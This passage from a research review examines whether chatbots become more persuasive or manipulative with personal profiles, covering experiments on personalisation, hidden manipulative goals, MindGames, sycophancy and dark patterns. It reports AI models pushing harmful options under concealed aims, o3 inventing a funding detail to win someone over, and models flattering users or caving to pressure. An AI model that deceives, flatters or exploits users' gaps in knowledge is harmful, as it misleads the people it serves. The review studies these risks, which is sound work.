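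Newer behaviour models cover far more situations. Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, outperformed the best specialised models across 160 psychology tasks. Pirolli and other researchers object in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. That would not matter to a manipulator, who needs only accurate predictions. But the predictions would have to be accurate for how people respond to a sales offer or a political argument, and laboratory tasks may be a poor guide to that.

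The experiments may understate the usefulness of a tutoring profile in one respect. In the two-option task and the trust game, the adversary could learn about a person from their first few choices and adjust. A seller who can make only one offer can't do this, so information from months of tutoring might be more useful to them than to the adversary. The experiments didn't test this, because none of the programs had a record of the person from before the session.

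## Whether a personal profile makes a chatbot more persuasive

A chatbot can start with a profile of the person it is talking to, unlike the programs in those experiments. Several research groups have tested whether this makes it more persuasive, using demographic facts, personality scores, survey answers and heart rates, but not tutoring profiles. Their results conflict, and some of the studies don't measure what a profile adds.

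### Debates, adverts and politics

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against another person or GPT-4. The researchers gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents without them about 64% of the time, not counting ties.

That figure doesn't show the added effect of the profile, because it compares an AI that had the facts with people who didn't. GPT-4 without the facts did not do significantly better than the human opponents, which suggests that the facts helped. But this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of two nearly equal gaps can be statistically significant while the other is not. The samples were also fairly small, with 300 people listed for each comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*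 (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). That paper combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Only Salvi and colleagues' study included a personalised chatbot, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of profiles.

Other studies use comparisons that are even harder to interpret. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which people donated more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after an unpersonalised one on an unrelated topic. The change of topic might explain the whole difference.

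Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) compared personalised and unpersonalised messages more directly. Across four studies, they had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. The messages advertised products, made political appeals or gave health advice. According to *Tailored to you*, people found the matched messages more persuasive than unpersonalised ones, and were willing to pay or donate more.

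The largest study found a much smaller effect. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They tailored the models' arguments to people's demographic details or starting opinions, both by changing the models' instructions and by training them further. This personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. The general training method and the persuasion strategy in the instructions made much more difference, and models that included more factual claims were more persuasive.

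Two other political studies found no significant gain from personalisation. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) compared messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals with messages it had not. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots discuss elections with voters and compared personalised chatbots with an unpersonalised control. Together with Hackenburg's large study, these results make a big average effect in politics unlikely, at least for this kind of profile, though they don't prove that the effect is zero.

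Research on advertising offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people chose between adverts by AI and adverts by human experts. In the first, both adverts suited the viewer's personality, and people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, not significantly different from an even split. In the second, the adverts used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. This suggests that AI is particularly good at persuasion that works on almost anyone. But the two studies differed in other ways, and neither compared an AI that had a profile with one that didn't.

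### What happens when the profile is wrong

All these studies gave the AI correct information about people, but a real profile contains mistakes. Caffier and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in two experiments with about 650 people each. Every participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, half written by humans and half by GPT-4.5. Some posts suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

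In the first experiment, accurate personalisation did not raise significantly more money than generic posts, and the researchers report that false personalisation reduced donations. These are the results of the second:

| | Accurate profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
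| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The donations and the ratings lead to very different conclusions about whether an unreliable profile is worth using. It is worth using if

chance it is right × gain when right > chance it is wrong × loss when wrong

An accurate profile raised donations by 2.6 percentage points and a false one lowered them by 0.1, so using profiles would increase donations on average if more than about 4% of the profiles were accurate. An accurate profile did not improve the ratings of the AI posts, and a false one lowered them by 0.39 points, so using profiles would not improve ratings however many were accurate. A charity would presumably care more about the donations, although 2.6% of ten cents is about a quarter of a cent.

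It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the gain in donations. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why personalisation worked only in the second. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the human writers did better in the second experiment because they wrote for people like themselves. However, the data did not show that the gain was limited to human-written posts.

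A tutoring profile would rarely be as wrong as these false profiles, which were wrong about almost everything. A tutor that mistakes boredom for confusion may still be right about the student's maths, age and interests.

### Predicting what will change someone's mind

A persuader could also use a person's history to choose which argument to send. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tested this with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they mark it with a delta symbol. The task was to predict which comments would earn a delta, using the person's earlier posts and comments, which averaged 784 per person.

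The researchers trained one language model to work out what would be useful to know about the person. For a post about healthcare, that might be whether they value individual freedom more than collective benefit. The system then searched the person's history for relevant entries, and another model turned those into a short profile. A third model predicted whether the comment would change the person's view. The table shows its results with and without the profile. F1 combines the share of real changes of view that the model correctly predicts with how often it is right when it predicts one.

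| Model making the prediction | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

F1 improved substantially for the larger Llama model, but F1 can rise just because a model predicts a change of view more often. AUC, which depends only on how well the model ranks the comments, rose by just 0.03 for the larger Llama model and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. A persuader choosing the best of several arguments would need good rankings, so the profile would be a modest help at most.

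With all three models, profiles containing only demographic facts did worse than the trained profiles, and with GPT-4o mini they did much worse than no profile. This might help explain why Hackenburg and colleagues, who used demographic facts and starting opinions, found such small effects.

Park and colleagues also looked at which past entries were most useful to different models. The rankings had almost no correlation from one model to another. If an entry revealed a lasting weakness in how someone reasons, it should have been useful across models. The system may have been learning what helped a particular model make predictions more than what would persuade a particular person.

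In addition, the study only predicted how people responded to comments by other Reddit users, and didn't send anyone an argument. People who post on ChangeMyView are also unusually open to disagreement.

### Five days of personalised advice

A chatbot that someone uses every day can build up a profile of them, which makes it more like a tutor. *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind study mentioned in the first section, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used summaries of the earlier conversations, another's used a long survey about the person's life and personality, and the control group's had neither.

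Time made more difference than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation didn't make them feel closer, even though people in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot seemed to know them.

After the first day, people in the personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no memories to draw on yet. Its instructions on how to personalise answers, which the control group's chatbot lacked, may have put people off by themselves. The gap between the survey group and the control group had roughly halved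 by the last day.

Memory may have had some influence by the end of the study. In a final task, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. People in the memory group accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of the impossible ones. This was one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust the result for that, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

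Disclosures of personal information also grew faster in the memory group, which averaged 3.3 against 3.0 in the control group. People in the memory group didn't report sharing more, so they may not have noticed. If this effect is real, a chatbot with a memory would collect better material for its profile of the user, which could matter more over a school year than over five days.

The study is only indirect evidence about persuasion because the chatbots weren't trying to persuade people of a particular view. The researchers also told them to use only the information they had and not to speculate about the person. A manipulative chatbot would have no reason to avoid such speculation.

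### A chatbot that reads heart rates

The strongest recent evidence that information about a person can make a chatbot more persuasive comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with hidden sensors. In it, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions about topics such as education or social media.

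In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings after each of the person's replies. It had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the readings. In the other two, it received neither the readings nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations, one of which had used it.

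People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without it (26%). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing, on a seven-point scale. People moved further away from the chatbot's position in six conversations in each condition.

These differences are large but very uncertain. Wei and colleagues estimate that sensing multiplied the odds of movement towards the chatbot by between 1.5 and 6.8, which would raise a 26% chance to between about 35% and 71%. The 93 conversations came from only 24 people. The researchers recruited all of them through a university, and most spoke Mandarin with the chatbot.

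The more serious problem is that the chatbot with the readings also had extra instructions. A chatbot that pays attention to tone might be more persuasive even without any data, so the experiment can't show how much the readings added. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations had slightly fewer turns. But a developer could tell any chatbot to ask fewer questions without using any readings.

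A smaller test that the researchers ran beforehand gives some reason to think the readings mattered. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 63 remarks that people had made while their heart rate was raised. Four judges then decided whether each of its replies had adapted to the speaker's emotion:

| | With instructions to adapt | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With readings | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| Without readings | 15.1% | 7.1% |

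The readings had no effect without the instructions, which had little effect on their own. But this doesn't show that the readings had to be accurate, because the judges assessed whether a reply seemed adapted, not whether it suited the person or was persuasive. Another person's heart rate might have produced replies that seemed just as adapted. A version of the main experiment with readings swapped between people could have tested whether accurate readings made the chatbot more persuasive.

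People were also poor judges of what influenced them. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. After the researchers told them, the ratings fell and the gap shrank to 0.33, with no matching drop in how far their opinions moved. Disclosure may therefore make people more critical of a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. However, the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the results. One participant said that even after learning about the sensing, they couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

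### Chatbots with hidden aims

A profile may matter less than the chatbot's goal. In another experiment, 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. Some decisions were about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral version's goal was to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and the third version had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

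People rated each option before and after the conversation. In the purchasing decisions, the odds of rating the promoted option above the good one were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative version as with the neutral one, enough to turn a 20% chance into a 57% chance. They were about eight times as high with the version that also had a list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, the odds were between five and six times as high with either manipulative version. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall.

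All three versions, including the neutral one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show how much the profile added. It does show that outcomes could differ greatly even when the chatbots had the same information. The manipulative versions also had instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with the person's traits, so some of their effect may have come from using the profile in a way the neutral version didn't. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

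Researchers in Germany have since reached a similar conclusion about investment advice. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reported that biased AI recommendations could put off even people who would have made excellent choices on their own. One of the researchers, Fabian Herweg, argued that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that the objectives built into the system matter most.

### Why the studies disagree

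Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the profiles contain. Age and political affiliation are weak clues to which argument will change someone's mind about a particular policy. What the person says about the policy is a much better clue, and a chatbot can ask for it. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% with chatbot conversations that responded to the reasons people gave for believing them, and the effect lasted two months.

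An "unpersonalised" chatbot usually personalises to some extent, because it reads each reply and responds to it. A profile can add only what the conversation doesn't reveal, so it should be more useful for a single message than for a long discussion. This is consistent with the gains that Matz and colleagues found using single messages. But Hackenburg and Margetts also used single messages and found no significant gain, so the length of the exchange can't be the whole explanation. Physical readings such as heart rate differ from most profiles because they change during the conversation and reveal something the person may not say.

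A profile also has less room to help if an AI's generic message is already strong. Meguellati and colleagues report that Lisa Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from personalisation over a well-written generic message. People's reactions to the posts in the donation experiments followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), accurate personalisation raised the average for human-written posts from 0.34 to 0.43. It raised the average for AI posts only from 0.65 to 0.68, which was not a significant difference.

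A large gain may also come from a weak comparison. In the donation study, AI posts matched to the reader's type were clearly more persuasive than mismatched posts, but no more persuasive than generic ones. Without the generic posts, the study would have found a benefit from matching that came mostly from how unpersuasive the mismatched posts were.

Finally, some researchers asked people how persuasive a message was, while others measured changes in opinion, willingness to follow advice or small amounts of money. Results on these measures don't always agree, as the donation and heart-rate studies show. Ratings of persuasiveness are the easiest to collect but probably the least useful for judging manipulation, because people can admire an argument that doesn't change their mind and may not notice why their opinion has changed.

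### How a tutoring profile compares

A tutoring profile is based on watching what a person does, unlike the demographic profiles that did poorly in political studies. As the example of the dishonest financial adviser suggested, it could be valuable for choosing claims about the subject being taught, if students have different weaknesses. For an argument about voting or which phone to buy, a maths profile would probably be no better than a list of demographic facts, and could be worse.

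The estimate of a learner's emotions also changes during a session, like the readings in the headset study. However, affect detectors are often wrong, and nobody has tested whether they would make a chatbot more persuasive. The headset study suggests they could only if the benefit came from the readings themselves and would also occur with data from clicks instead of heart rates.

A personal profile may make less difference today because a modern chatbot can write a strong argument without knowing anything about the reader, and it can ask a student what they think before replying. A profile may still help when the student cannot follow the standard argument. A tutor that knows their level could explain it in simpler terms, which would make both honest and dishonest arguments more persuasive.

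Students may also react differently to a chatbot that knows about them. The people in the DeepMind study had no reason to expect this from a new chatbot, and personalisation at first made them less willing to take its advice. Students expect a tutor to remember what they got wrong last week, so they might not find it intrusive when the tutor mentions it. That would remove one of the few disadvantages of personalisation that the experiments found, but this is a guess, since the study's participants were adults asking about their relationships.

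A tutoring company could also try different messages on the same students for months and learn from who renewed a subscription or came back the next day, whereas the researchers mostly saw each participant once.

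## Persuading people about things they do not understand

A tutoring profile is most detailed about what a person doesn't know. That detail is valuable to a persuader if persuasion depends on knowing exactly what each person is missing. If people are simply easier to persuade about things they don't understand, a persuader could pick an unfamiliar subject and would not need the profile.

### How knowledge protects people

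Psychologists often explain persuasion with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. In this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message take the central route and judge it by its arguments. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how confident or friendly the speaker seems. Opinions changed this way tend not to last. Someone who doesn't understand a subject may have to rely on cues even if they are willing to think hard.

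In 1985, Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler measured how much people could recall about protecting the environment, then showed them a message arguing against it. People who could recall little were more persuaded by a longer message, while people who could recall a lot tended to reject weak arguments. Knowledge may not fully explain this difference, because people who know a lot about the environment probably also care more about it.

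Knowing almost nothing can also protect people, because an argument they can't follow is unlikely to move them. The psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that a message has to be both understood and accepted:

chance of persuasion = chance of understanding × chance of accepting what is understood

Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of understanding a technical argument for buying shares, and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do. Their chance of being persuaded is 16%. An expert with those figures reversed also has a 16% chance, and someone in the middle, with 50% for each, has a 25% chance.

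A good tutor could remove the beginner's protection by using a learner model to find the right level for its explanation. If the explanation gave the beginner an 80% chance of understanding the argument, but didn't teach them how to check it, the chance of persuasion would rise to 64%. These figures are invented for illustration.

### Confusing people on purpose

A persuader can also create confusion instead of looking for it. *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence* (Davis and Knowles, 1999) describes selling charity note cards door to door. The seller gave the price as "300 pennies" and immediately added, "It's a bargain." The technique worked only when the seller said both parts in that order. Davis and Knowles believed the odd price briefly interrupted people's resistance and made them more open to what they heard next.

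Kardes, Fennis and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure*, tried the same trick on 147 supermarket customers and 155 students they invited to join a campus group. Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014), in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining*, used it to request donations from people leaving an arts centre. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Study | Request | Comparison groups | Confusing price, then reframing |
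|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Knowles, four experiments | Buy charity note cards | 25–50% | 65–90% |
| Kardes and colleagues | Buy a box of sweets for €1 | 44% | 65% |
| Kardes and colleagues | Join a student group for €3 | 13% | 30% |
| Feeley and colleagues | Give $3 to charity | 16% | 31% |

The effect in both of Kardes and colleagues' field experiments is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people. A study of that size would miss a real difference of 15 points about two times out of three, so the result is weak evidence against the technique.

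Studies of a related trick, in which a stranger asks for an odd amount such as 37 cents, also provide some support. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* found an average correlation of 0.27 across 17 comparisons, with a larger effect for small requests. Feeley and colleagues found no benefit from asking for $3.17 instead of $3. Briefly confusing people probably raises compliance, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and these studies involved a few dollars or euros.

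Kardes and colleagues also measured how much the students disliked ambiguity. Among those who disliked it most, the technique raised membership from 17% to 43%. Among the others, the increase from 9% to 16% was not statistically significant. But the odd wording didn't seem to put anybody off, so a recruiter could use it on everyone and would need a profile only to decide whom to approach first.

In a third experiment, students watched a video arguing for a tuition increase. In the full technique, the speaker called the increase "7,500 pennies" and then restated it as $75. Students who disliked ambiguity gave the increase an average score of 28.2 after the full technique, 20.7 after ordinary wording, and 14.3 if the speaker never cleared up the confusion. So a student who is stuck may be a poor target for a sales offer unless the offer seems to end the confusion. This is a guess, because being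 puzzled by a price for two seconds is very different from being stuck on algebra.

### A game about what the other player knows

The sellers in those experiments knew nothing about their customers. In MindGames, a game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a persuader needs to know what another player, the target, knows and wants. The persuader tries to get the target to choose one of three proposals on a subject such as school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four.

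In every game, revealing two of the facts the target lacks will win it over, but revealing all of them will push it towards a proposal the persuader doesn't want. In an invented example, the target values money for the school, choice for students and animal welfare. It gives a proposal one point for each of these it knows the proposal will raise and subtracts one for each it knows the proposal will lower. It doesn't know that A saves money, that C harms animals, or that B saves money and widens choice.

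| Proposal | Points at first | After learning about A and C | After learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The persuader should therefore tell the target about A and C but not B. If the target valued other things, the persuader might need to reveal different facts.

The target was a program that followed the points exactly. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one version of the game, but had to ask in the other.

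Guessing works badly in this game. Two of the nine facts are needed, two ruin the persuader's chances and five make no difference. If the persuader mentions n facts at random, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts. The part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six facts.

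Human persuaders won 29% of games when they had to ask what the target knew and wanted, and 22% when they were told at the start, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% when it was told. When it had to ask, it often failed to do so, and it did no better than the 10% that the researchers allowed for chance. When they made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of 20 games without being told in advance. A profile of the target therefore gave o1-preview a large advantage, but it could gain a similar advantage by asking the right questions.

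### Persuading people without asking

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and used people as the targets instead of the program. In one experiment, the researchers told the targets what to value and paid them for choosing well. In another, the targets followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. When the persuader had the information from the start, that information now included the target's survey answers. The table shows how often each persuader won.

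| Target | Human, had to ask | Human, had the information | o3, had to ask | o3, had the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

The information gave o3 a 59-point gain against the program but only a 15-point gain against people playing a role, and the smaller gain was not significant. The gain with people's own values was 51 points, which would be alarming if it were reliable, but it comes from only 41 games. The researchers had excluded about three-quarters of o3's completed games because the person's first choice didn't match the values estimated from the survey. Having the information multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22 in the remaining games, but this estimate fell to 1.8 and was no longer significant when the researchers included the excluded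 games.

People made o3's task easier by volunteering what they knew and wanted. When o3 lacked this information, it asked the role-players only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 when it played with the program, and still won half of its games with them.

The role-players were also more flexible than the program, which kept its first choice whenever two proposals had equal points. When o3 had to ask, it persuaded 51% of the role-players, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Across the experiment, the role-players' choices were still never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better in 19% of games.

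The conversations based on people's own values are more worrying. The researchers had told o3 only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect things like the health of marine life. In one game about ocean energy, o3 told someone that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, a detail it had made up. The person asked several sensible questions but had no way to check the answers, and then chose o3's proposal.

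Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 did well partly by flooding people with information, although that explanation would fit Wood and her colleagues' finding about long messages. The number of facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success, and among the role-players, persuaders who wrote longer messages tended to do worse.

The researchers conclude that o3 persuades people without planning how to change what is in their minds. They acknowledge that it may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as a general weakness at planning over several steps or difficulty with such an unhelpful partner. o3 is also an old model now, and a newer one might ask better questions.

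These results are only a rough guide to the value of a learner model, because the profile in MindGames listed what the target knew about the decision and what they cared about. A persuader with a maths profile would still have to ask about both.

### An unfamiliar flood project

In MindGames, saying too much could lose the game, but this is rarely as serious a problem for ordinary persuaders. *Personalized to Persuade* describes a simpler situation, in which one set of arguments had to work on everyone. It asked 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city planning a system of flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the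 experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

Every participant got the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance. The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis in the warm version. Its explanations were either plain or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, for example with analogies from their profession.

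| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of those who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence the most, although its lead over the warm, tailored one was not significant. Tailoring made the neutral assistant about seven points less persuasive. The researchers suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since they made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Tailoring and praise may also have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

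Neither warmth nor familiarity made the assistant more persuasive by itself. This fits poorly with a simple version of the elaboration likelihood model, under which people who knew nothing about the project should have been especially open to such cues.

Most people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it, whichever assistant they got. Overall, 57% of them switched, compared with only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it. The study had no group that answered twice without talking to an assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. But random changes of mind would not easily explain why so many more people moved in the assistant's direction.

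Familiarity with AI didn't protect people either. Participants who said they knew more about terms such as "token" and "hallucination" trusted the assistant less to be honest but were more likely to follow it. They rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may partly measure confidence.

The decision had no consequences for the participants. The project had no correct budget, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody in the study knew the project well, so it can't show how much ignorance contributed. The assistant tailored its answers to people's backgrounds, not to gaps in their knowledge, and could only change how it presented an argument. A tutor that knew someone misunderstood probability could choose a different argument about flood risk.

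### Quiz answers and false explanations

Quiz answers can be checked, so quizzes make it possible to tell good influence from bad. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to take an online quiz while a partner tried to talk them into particular answers. The partner was either another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people accepted it about 46% of the time from Claude and 35% of the time from a person. Compared with having no partner, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with a misleading Claude and 8 points lower with a misleading person.

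Claude also helped more than human partners did when arguing for the right answers, raising accuracy by about 12 points compared with their 8. Quiz takers therefore had good reason to listen to it if they couldn't tell which kind of partner they had. Claude had no record of what each person knew before the quiz, so the experiment shows that an AI can mislead people without a learner model, but not whether a learner model would have made the misleading version worse.

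Explanations can also make a false claim more convincing. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge news headlines, collecting 11,780 judgements. An AI then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also led people to believe false headlines and doubt true ones more than incorrect labels alone did.

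However, people found explanations with faulty logic less credible, which weakened the deception. This suggests that people can sometimes reject a bad explanation without knowing the subject, by noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow. A tutoring profile that records who tends to miss such errors might therefore help a manipulator identify people who are easier to deceive, though Danry and colleagues didn't test such a profile.

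### Ignorance or a record of it

On present evidence, a persuader probably gains more from a person's ignorance than from a detailed record of what that person doesn't know. The flood assistant used the same arguments on everyone, and most of those who had approved the budget turned against it. Claude misled quiz takers without having profiles of them, and o3 won many of its games against people while asking them almost no questions. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared people who understood the subject with people who didn't.

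Some persuaders may not target ignorance even when they could. The hidden goal given to the customer assistants increased exploitation less for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for other customers. But the assistants had no list of specific misconceptions, so a tutoring profile might give them more weaknesses to exploit.

As in the example of the dishonest adviser, a record should help most when people have different gaps in their understanding. A persuader could also use it to learn things that people can't say about themselves. Someone can tell a chatbot that they care about animal welfare or want to save money, but a student who ignores compound interest will probably say that they understand interest. The chatbot would have to set them a problem to discover the mistake. Few customers would agree to take a maths test before hearing about a loan, but students solve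 problems for a tutor every day, so the tutor's record may already show the mistake.

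## Dark patterns and motivation data in learning products

A tutoring company can profit from what it knows about students without persuading them of anything. It can make the button for the paid plan the easiest to press, hide the way to cancel, or send a reminder when a student is likely to respond. A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not make if they were informed and unhurried. Researchers have documented many dark patterns in online shops and companion chatbots. There is less evidence about learning products, though the language app Duolingo has published descriptions of how two of its systems work.

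### Tricks of layout and wording

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, sent a program through about 11,000 shopping websites, where it put products in the cart and went to the checkout. They found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11% of the sites. The program examined only text, so it would have missed tricks that rely on colour or layout. Mathur and colleagues describe dark patterns by five features, and a single design can have several:

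- **Asymmetric:** one choice is easier than another, such as a large "accept" button with the opt-out on a different page.
- **Covert:** users can't see how the design steers them. A shop might add a poor option just to make another look better.
- **Deceptive:** the design creates a false belief, for example with a "limited-time" discount that starts again when the page reloads.
- **Hides information:** the site delays or obscures something users need to know, such as extra charges.
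- **Restrictive:** the site removes choices, for instance by accepting only sign-ups through a social media account.

Learning companies have faced complaints about such designs too. In September 2025, the study-help company Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that Chegg made subscriptions hard to cancel and kept charging some people who had asked to cancel.

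Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well dark patterns work. They told Americans that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, then varied how hard it was to decline. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to sit through timed information screens and answer a confusingly worded question. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers never charged them. Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) give the results:

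| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The price of the plan made little difference. The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one did not cause a similar backlash, so a company could use the mild version to more than double its sales without upsetting many customers.

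Everyone in a group saw the same screens, so these effects required no personal information. But less educated people were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns. A tutoring product with data on which students struggled with reading could, in principle, show a confusing question only to them.

### Chatbots that befriend and flatter

A chatbot can also use dark patterns in what it writes. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six dark patterns, such as favouring the developer's own products. Other language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them.

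The most relevant category for a learning app is "user retention", in which the chatbot tries to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. This appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts designed to provoke it, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The models are now old, and ordinary users would see this behaviour less often because few try to provoke it.

DarkBench found sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in only 13% of replies, but it tested one reply at a time. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by having a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The tested models still did not reliably resist long pressure. When the user made an emotional appeal, the tested model's position weakened 44% of the time. Where a model's reasoning was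 visible, it often still contained the correct answer when the model gave in.

A tutor that gave in like this could keep a student happy without correcting the mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a sycophantic assistant could reinforce novices' misconceptions as they tried to fix a machine-learning program. Of the 24 participants, 17 didn't notice the sycophancy, so novices could have liked the assistant for behaviour that was holding them back.

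England's Department for Education says learning chatbots should not call themselves "I", in order to limit friendship with them. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, doubt that this helps. They describe a study in which saying "The system" instead of "I" made no difference to how human or trustworthy a chatbot seemed, although adding a voice made it seem more human. The participants were adults, so children may react differently.

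### Companions that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving.

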